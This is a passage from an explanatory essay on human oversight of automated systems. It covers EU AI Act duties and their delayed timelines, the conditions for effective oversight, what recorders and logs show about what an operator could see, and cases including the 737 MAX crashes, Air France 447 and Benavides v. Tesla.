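Article 13 requires instructions that are accessible and comprehensible to deployers, so a document that only the gas company's engineers read might satisfy it. The duty to reach the person on shift comes from the other two articles. RTR, the Austrian regulator, explains in *Deployer obligations* that providers supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers then assign suitable people to use them.

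None of the three articles places a duty on the operator personally or excuses an operator whose employer or supplier has breached its own duty. Such a breach would still be useful evidence that the operator could not have known about a limitation, while compliance by the employer and supplier could count against the operator. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions.

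### Dates and missing standards

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect mainly on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

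Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards, and the new duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. A private gas company could therefore install a newly bought leak detector of an older design in 2030, and no one would have to give its operators the information in Article 13. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

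The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to companies, which was to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

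If a second company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to put the system to high-risk use.

Companies still lack detailed guidance on what counts as adequate oversight. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines that cover all three articles.

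Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus delayed the Act's excessive demands but did not remove them. Operators might instead object to the delay, since for now they supervise these systems without the protection the Act was meant to provide.

### What effective oversight requires

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four requirements from that purpose.

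| Requirement | What the overseer needs | How it might fail in the gas control room |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The "stop" button sends a request that nobody reads |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of an action that would reduce it | Nobody has mentioned the effect of cold |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The shift is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
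| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A bonus for uninterrupted supply discourages shutdowns |

Sterz and colleagues hold that meeting the first three requirements makes a person morally responsible, and so propose the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, a company that keeps its operators ignorant cannot claim that those operators were responsible for preventing harm. An operator who met all three requirements but didn't care about preventing harm would be responsible but ineffective.

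Their definition of epistemic access requires that the person "has sufficient knowledge", which sounds like actual awareness. Carla missed a valve reading in plain view, so she did not have that knowledge and, on a literal reading, was not responsible. Article 14 requires only that the system enable people to understand and detect, so awareness need only be attainable. The legal wording suits a design duty better, because a manufacturer can make a reading easy to see but can't ensure that an operator looks at it.

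The Act covers the first two requirements much better than the others. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to understand and how they must be able to intervene. It mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions fatigue, boredom or conflicting incentives, though an employer's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover them.

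The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, divides the problem of knowledge into three parts: the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A warning about cold weather in the instructions makes the information available. The operator also needs the outdoor temperature to detect that the warning matters tonight. To interpret it correctly, the operator needs to know roughly how much less they can rely on the system's silence in the cold.

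They also distinguish layers of oversight. A person watching in real time sees individual outputs, developers may see the combined results of thousands, and compliance officers check whether the organization meets its legal obligations. Some limitations are visible only in the combined results. If the leak detector slowly became less accurate as its sensors aged, an operator might notice nothing odd on any one night, and someone with access to a year of data would have to tell them. Baum and colleagues suggest that, for AI agents, the limits a supervisor sets in advance may also count as oversight under Article 14.

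Adding overseers does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation should reduce the risk, but only if neither person assumes the other has checked the match properly.

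### Whether anyone can test compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the gas company has instructions, a stop button and a training certificate for each operator. But the people who had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers would have passed a similar checklist.

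An inspector could come closer to testing what Article 14 requires by inserting errors into the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch. To be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 90 percent of serious errors, the inspector would need them to catch 29 out of 29. To show a catch rate above 99 percent with the same confidence, they would need to catch 299 out of 299. If real errors occurred once in 1,000 cases, the overseers would have to review about 299,000 ordinary cases to encounter 299 errors. Inserting errors more often would shorten the test, but overseers who have learned to expect errors may look harder than they normally would.

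Gaube and colleagues doubt that standard evaluation methods can assess human oversight, because it depends on the people, the technology and the organization together, and the legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements. A result from one control room may not hold in another with fewer staff, so each workplace should be tested rather than assessed only by checklist. If overseers fail an experiment, that is strong evidence that they lack what they need, though passing is weaker evidence that they have it.

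### A person to blame

Critics fear that oversight rules will protect companies more than the public. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control, and that blame sometimes shifts from designers and organizations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. They cite M. C. Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The overseer absorbs the blame that would otherwise fall on the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

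Article 14 of the EU AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so appointing an overseer is no substitute for a safe design. The duties fall on companies, and an operator accused of missing an error could use Article 26 to ask what training and authority the employer had provided.

That defence helps only after something has gone wrong, and the operator may have to get the evidence from the employer. Expecting blame can also change how people do the job. Sterz and colleagues say that accountability may make overseers more attentive. They add that if overseers must file a report every time they override a system, some will let a bad output stand for fear that they could not justify overruling it. The criticism is therefore strongest where a company appoints someone without meeting the four requirements. Faas and colleagues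 found that participants in their grading workshops wanted a clear account of their role and of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which is roughly what Articles 13 and 26 should give them.

### Aircraft rules

Civil aviation keeps its own safety rules, which the Commission must adapt to take account of the AI Act's requirements. In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1302, which dates from 2013, requires manufacturers of large aircraft to show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks for which the cockpit equipment is intended. The information must be clear, and crews must be able to reach and use it in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour matters to flying the aircraft.

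The second, 14 CFR 25.1322, covers alerts. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what, if anything, to do about it. The crew must be able to detect and understand the alert easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur at once. The rule ranks alerts as warnings, cautions and advisories by how quickly the crew must respond, and requires designers to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

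The aviation rules are stricter than Article 13 about timing, because information that takes five minutes to find is not usable in a two-minute emergency. Compliance is also easier to test than under Article 14, since a manufacturer can give crews defined tasks in a simulator, although this tests only the failures that someone thought to include.

US regulators may let a manufacturer certify a modified aircraft to an earlier standard if meeting the latest one would be impractical. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had obtained exceptions from parts of the alerting rule for the 737 MAX, after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

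### What 737 MAX pilots could not have known

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air), MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

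Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets training requirements, had agreed to this without knowing how far Boeing had extended the system to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

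On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down. The crew countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots did not know the system existed. They could see the trim wheel turning and feel the nose drop, and a general procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself called for cutting power to the trim motor. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely.

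The danger, or at least its remedy, was therefore not strictly unknowable. In Naumov and Tao's terms, someone who recognized the symptoms could have known how to prevent the crash without knowing what was causing them. But the symptoms did not closely match what pilots had practised, because the movement stopped and started, and the pilots also had several other alerts to attend to. The earlier crew did not record in the log that they had used the cut-off switches, so the next crew could not learn this from it.

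One of the missing alerts, "AOA DISAGREE", might have helped. Boeing had intended every MAX to display it when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge and did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. It told the FAA and airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

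The alert would not have mentioned MCAS, and a pilot who had never heard of the system would have had no reason to infer from two disagreeing sensors that the tail was about to move. The alert would have given the pilot a fact (level 1) without its meaning (level 2). But Indonesia's investigators noted that if the alert had appeared on the earlier flight, the crew could have reported it and mechanics might have traced the bad sensor.

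Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if a malfunction caused unwanted tail movement, pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, the usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated only the tail movement, without the faulty sensor that would cause it or the alerts that would accompany it. Boeing thus assumed that pilots would have much less to work out than the Lion Air crew did.

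### Whether a manual is enough

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines descriptions of the symptoms and reminded pilots of the procedure. Boeing also told airlines about MCAS by name. On 10 March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The first officer suggested cutting off the trim motor, and the captain agreed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

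The disclosure evidently reached this crew, since they began the procedure, but it did not prepare them for the difficulty they met halfway through. The National Transportation Safety Board later commented that with good crew management, the existing procedures would have allowed them to recover, and it criticized the Ethiopian investigators for saying too little about the crew's performance. The engines had stayed near take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. Even if the Board is right, the crew had to remember a bulletin, interpret conflicting alerts and control their speed within a few minutes, so they deserve less blame than a crew that simply failed to follow a known instruction.

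In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe such systems and give crews a procedure for malfunctions. The law also required modern alerting systems on newly approved large aircraft, but in 2022 Congress exempted designs already awaiting approval, including two versions of the MAX. In return, it required safety improvements such as an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

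Describing a limitation in a manual is much better than not mentioning it, because operators can't recall what they were never told. But the description makes the limitation part of an operator's attainable awareness only if the operator can connect it with the current situation in time to act. In the gas control room at three in the morning, an operator might not make that connection from a sentence on page 212 of the instructions, but would from a message on the screen that reads "−14 degrees: detector may miss one leak in five".

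Even a prominent warning can be too vague to help an operator judge when to rely on a system. "The system may not detect all leaks" is true every night, so it cannot tell an operator on which nights the detector is reliable. Such a warning may still help the provider in court. If disclosure alone shifted liability to the operator, providers would have a reason to list every conceivable fault and fix fewer of them.

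Shifting responsibility to the operator is fair when the limitation is specific and the operator can recognize when it applies and do something practical about it. For example, an employer can reasonably expect an operator to send a crew to inspect the pipes if the operator has learned not to rely on the detector below −10, can see the temperature and has a crew ready. Shifting responsibility is unfair if the employer never passed on the instructions or has no inspection crew on nights, or if the provider could have cheaply corrected the fault but warned about it instead. Boeing could have made MCAS compare both sensors before moving the tail, as it later did, and this would have made safety depend far less on what the pilots knew.

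## Reconstructing what an operator could see

Whether an operator could have acted on a reading or warning depends on what was in front of them at the time, which investigators have to work out from recordings. Most recorders store what a machine measured or did, but the screen may have displayed something different, or displayed it later, and the operator may not have looked.

At Three Mile Island, the plant's computer registered alarms as they occurred, but the printer that listed them fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. An analyst who assumed the crew could read each alarm on the printout as soon as it was registered would be wrong by hours.

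### What recorders keep and omit

| Record | What it usually holds | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-data recorder | At least 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions | Part of what the screens displayed |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and sounds from the last two hours, or 25 hours on some newer aircraft | Anything the pilots noticed but did not mention |
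| Car event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brake use in the seconds before a crash | Most messages to the driver |
| Storage system for automated driving | When the system switched on or off, demanded a takeover or was overridden | Whether the driver noticed the demand |
| Ship's voyage data recorder | Bridge speech, position, speed and images of the radar screen | Where the officers were looking |
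| Control-room alarm log | When each alarm began, when someone acknowledged it and when it cleared | Often, which screen was open |
| Log of a high-risk AI system | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Often, what the person overseeing it saw |

Ships come closest to recording the display, because investigators can replay the radar picture that was displayed. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, requires much less. For each event, such as a takeover demand, the car's storage system records the reason and the time to the nearest second. An entry for a takeover demand proves that the system issued it, but not that the buzzer worked.

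Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. This requirement follows the same delayed timetable as the Act's oversight duties. The Article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where it must include the period of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, a company could keep all of the model's output without recording that the operator's screen showed only the first three lines.

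### Dekker's five steps

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) proposes a way to infer from such records what people understood. Dekker published it 13 years before he attacked "loss of situation awareness" as a label applied in hindsight.

Take Ben, whose valve reading was somewhere in a list of 300 values. Suppose investigators have assembled this timeline.

| Time | Plant's log | Ben's screen | Ben's task |
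|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Cooling valve reaches 90 percent | Temperatures, all normal | Routine check |
| 3:03 | Pressure alarm on another vessel | That vessel's controls | Lowering its pressure |
| 3:09 | Valve still at 90 percent | Lines 1 to 40 of the list | Finding that vessel's flow rate |
| 3:11 | Valve still at 90 percent | That vessel's controls | Telephoning a technician |
| 3:20 | Ben's reactor overheats | Temperature alarm | Responding to it |

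Dekker's steps would go as follows:

1. Set out the events in the language of the job. "Ben opened the list at 3:09" is better than "Ben failed to diagnose the fault", which already contains a judgement. Investigators look for changes in people's behaviour, actions they took to influence the process, and changes the machine made by itself.
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes, and explain the choice of starting point. Ben's might start with the pressure alarm, though whoever put the valve reading in a long list acted much earlier.
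3. Rebuild how the process and the displays changed during each episode. The log alone would suggest that Ben had the valve reading open at 3:09. In fact it was on line 212, and he had not scrolled that far.
4. Identify what the person was trying to do, what held their attention and what knowledge they were using. Investigators can ask what was normal at that stage, what colleagues were doing and which goals conflicted. Ben may have learned what a wide-open valve means without the lesson coming to mind while he was dealing with pressure.
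5. Only then describe the events in psychological terms, linking each claim to evidence. "The pressure problem held Ben's attention from 3:03" rests on the screens he opened and the call he made.

The last step matters because other people can check each link. Dekker accepts that any reconstruction is provisional but wants it to account for all the known data.

He starts by assuming that whatever people did made sense to them, given their goals and what they knew. This is a good way to find explanations, but it can't distinguish a reasonable operator from a careless one, since skipping a check to finish a novel also makes sense to the operator who does it. An investigator who wants to assign blame still has to compare what the operator did with what their duties required.

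### Available and observable data

Data were available if they were physically present, and observable if someone doing the operator's task at that moment could be expected to notice and use them. Dekker takes this distinction from David Woods and colleagues (1994).

He applies it to American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 after turning left, away from its intended route. Boeing, which made the aircraft, listed the indications of the turn, including a curved path on the map display, a needle displaced to the right, 16 degrees of bank and moving heading indicators. But Boeing added that the map would have shown the path "if selected", and that the crew "may have" tuned a radio beacon that would have given another clue. Those two indications may therefore not have been available. For the other indications, investigators would still need to establish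 what the pilots were attending to during the turn.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, its satellite navigation receiver had lost its antenna signal and begun estimating the position from speed and heading. The receiver displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in letters much smaller than the position itself. The officers relied on the estimated positions for about 34 hours. The letters were on the display throughout, but an officer who came only to copy down the position could easily miss them.

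Dekker describes three habits that make investigators forget this difference. The first is joining scattered fragments into a theme. The official Cali report used remarks from more than half an hour of flight to argue that the crew were in a hurry, though each remark had its own context. The second is listing what people could have done and treating the list as an explanation. The third is searching the rules and the data afterwards for whatever would have fitted the situation, then judging people for missing it.

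Dekker's objection to "could have" goes too far for questions of blame. As he argues, saying that Ben could have scrolled to line 212 does not explain why he didn't. But nobody can assess attainable awareness without considering what did not happen. Dekker's third and fourth steps keep that assessment realistic by limiting it to the screens, tasks and time Ben actually had.

### Experiments on hindsight

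Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how much knowing the outcome changes judgements of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said it should. Others saw parallel evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

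Experts can also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points. The reviewers knew about an injury in both versions, so the result concerns its severity rather than whether anyone could have foreseen it.

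Hindsight bias varies between studies. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies.

Investigators can be justified in revising their estimate of a risk after an accident. Suppose they think a pump's chance of failing on a given night is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. Their estimate is 5.5 percent. After the pump fails, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and their estimate of the original risk rises to about 9.2 percent. They would be right to use 9.2 percent when deciding whether to replace similar pumps. But an operator who had the same information before the failure should be judged on the 5.5 percent estimate.

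Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less hindsight bias among neuropsychologists who first wrote down a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. An investigator could list what else a valve reading of 90 percent might have meant that night. Hiding the outcome from reviewers is more reliable. A company could give qualified operators the record of Ben's shift up to 3:19 and ask what they would check. It could mix in records of uneventful shifts so that the operators don't assume something went wrong. Courts can seldom hide the outcome, because jurors usually know that somebody was hurt.

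### The unrecorded displays of Flight 447

The flight recorder on Air France Flight 447 recorded the airspeed shown on the left side of the cockpit and on the standby instrument, but not the airspeed shown on the right, where the junior co-pilot sat as he flew the aircraft into a stall. BEA established that the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the standby instrument for 54. For the right display, it could give only an upper limit of 61 seconds.

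The recorder also did not record the position of the flight director bars, the guidance symbols that may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose. BEA had to work out from other data what the bars would have shown, so the claim that his display indicated nose-up inputs is a reconstruction, though a well-founded one.

In 2011, the BEA recommended that regulators require flight recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the flight information shown on the right-hand pilot's displays. It also recommended that airliners carry an image recorder that films the whole instrument panel, with very strict rules on who could see the footage. Such footage would have shown what speed was displayed to the co-pilot, but not whether he looked at it.

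Pilots' unions object that employers, prosecutors or the media might obtain the images. They also argue that viewers would misread pictures of people at work, and that the money would be better spent on recording more data. Their fear of leaks has some basis. In 2011, before BEA's final report on the crash, *Popular Mechanics* published cockpit dialogue in translation, which Salmon and colleagues quote at the start of their analysis. BEA condemned the release of dialogue it had left out of its own reports.

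Filming only the panel removes much of the privacy objection, because investigators need to see the instruments, not the pilots' faces. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, allows designers to keep the heads and shoulders of seated pilots out of the frame. American law also forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to publish cockpit video. Neither measure stops a court in another country from using a recording, so the unions have reason to want protection agreed before cameras are installed.

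ICAO now requires large aircraft to record what the electronic displays show the crew and how the crew operate switches, but only for types whose manufacturers applied for approval from 2023 onwards. Airliners stay in production for decades, and the main models flying today predate that cutoff. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has asked for cockpit image recorders since 2000, but the Federal Aviation Administration has not required them on airliners.

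### Benavides v. Tesla

Cars with driver assistance may store far more data than the standard crash recorder does. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit and raising the speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

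The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes pretrial evidence establishing that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee of them. Its last alert before that, 66 seconds before the crash, was a message that cruise control would not brake while he held down the accelerator.

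The order also lists as undisputed that Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the driver received no other alerts. If the late alert did appear, it came when the car was only about 150 feet from impact. The message would have been available on the dashboard, but hardly observable to the driver while he was reaching for the floor.

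McGee could still have seen the danger through the windscreen. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at that speed. The evidence that he did not see the danger came from his call to the emergency services, in which he said, "I wasn't looking."

The logs also showed that in the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again, so he had almost certainly noticed the lockouts. The same logs counted against Tesla, which had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his use of the system.

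Much of this evidence was slow to emerge. After a crash, the car compiles a package of data from which engineers can make a video of what its systems detected. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it could not find the package. In late 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer and discovered that the car had also sent it to Tesla after the crash. The judge found negligence rather than deliberate concealment and ordered Tesla to pay the related costs. An operator accused of missing a warning may likewise depend on the manufacturer for proof that the system gave no warning.

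In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that the court should not have admitted the evidence about the data. The judge refused in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August. No ruling has been reported since.

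*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that camera-based driver monitoring was not yet customary. It also invokes a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by what was known when the product was made, a protection from hindsight that operators need too. But the National Transportation Safety Board, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, had already urged Tesla and five other carmakers to improve how their systems detect inattention. A warning written before an accident is much better evidence of what someone should have foreseen than an expert's opinion written afterward.

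### From a record to a conclusion about awareness

A single record rarely settles what an operator knew. The conclusions it can support differ in how much other evidence they need.

| Conclusion | What the evidence must establish | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness was impossible | Nothing available to the operator distinguished danger from safety | Another source, such as a colleague, a noise or the view outside |
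| Awareness was attainable | The information was observable, and the operator had the training, the time and a reason to use it | Competent people usually miss it in the same conditions |
| The operator was actually aware | The operator said or did something that makes sense only if they knew | Another explanation for the words or the action |

Investigators can sometimes prove from the equipment alone that an operator could not have known something, as when a control room has no reading for a valve. But the proof has to cover every source of information the operator had. Tesla's logs could show that McGee received no alert about the Tahoe, but investigators would also have to consider what he could see through the windscreen.

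To establish what an operator could have been aware of, investigators need evidence about people as well as equipment. In Ben's case, they could use a simulator to measure how long an ordinary operator takes to reach line 212, but they would also have to judge whether the other vessel could have waited.

Actual awareness is the hardest to establish because different states of mind can lead to the same conduct. An operator who does nothing may not have seen the reading, may have attributed it to warm weather, or may have understood the danger and decided to wait. Even a clear action may be ambiguous. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a finding that a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home had fully pressed the accelerator, but that finding does not establish whether the driver meant to do so. Asking operators is of limited help, since they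 now know the outcome too and may face a trial.

Eye tracking helps show which parts of a screen someone looked at, not just what the screen displayed. A tracker accurate to one degree can locate a gaze to within about 1.2 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. That is precise enough to show which large gauge someone looked at, but not which line of Ben's list. Looking at something is also evidence only of level 1 awareness.

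Driver-monitoring cameras are less precise but can record whether someone was facing the road. In the Uber case, video from inside the car showed that Rafaela Vasquez was looking down, but the two sides disagreed about what she was looking at. McGee's Tesla monitored attention by sensing his hands on the wheel, which is even weaker evidence because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. The pilots' objection to constant filming applies in other workplaces too, and an employer who wants to film staff should first agree with them on who may see the recordings.

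Approval logs from the supervision of AI agents are better evidence that a supervisor was unaware of what a request contained than that they were aware of it. A supervisor who approves a 600-word request after four seconds would have had time to read only about 17 words at 250 words a minute. Three minutes would be long enough to read the whole request, but the supervisor may have spent that time doing something else.

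A company can make these logs more useful by storing each request exactly as it appeared on screen, including which parts were collapsed, along with the other requests waiting at the time. For the few approvals that could cause serious harm, it could also ask the supervisor to write a sentence on what they expect to happen. A specific answer is about as close as a log can get to recording level 3 awareness. If the company requires a written answer for every request, supervisors will soon paste in the same sentence each time.
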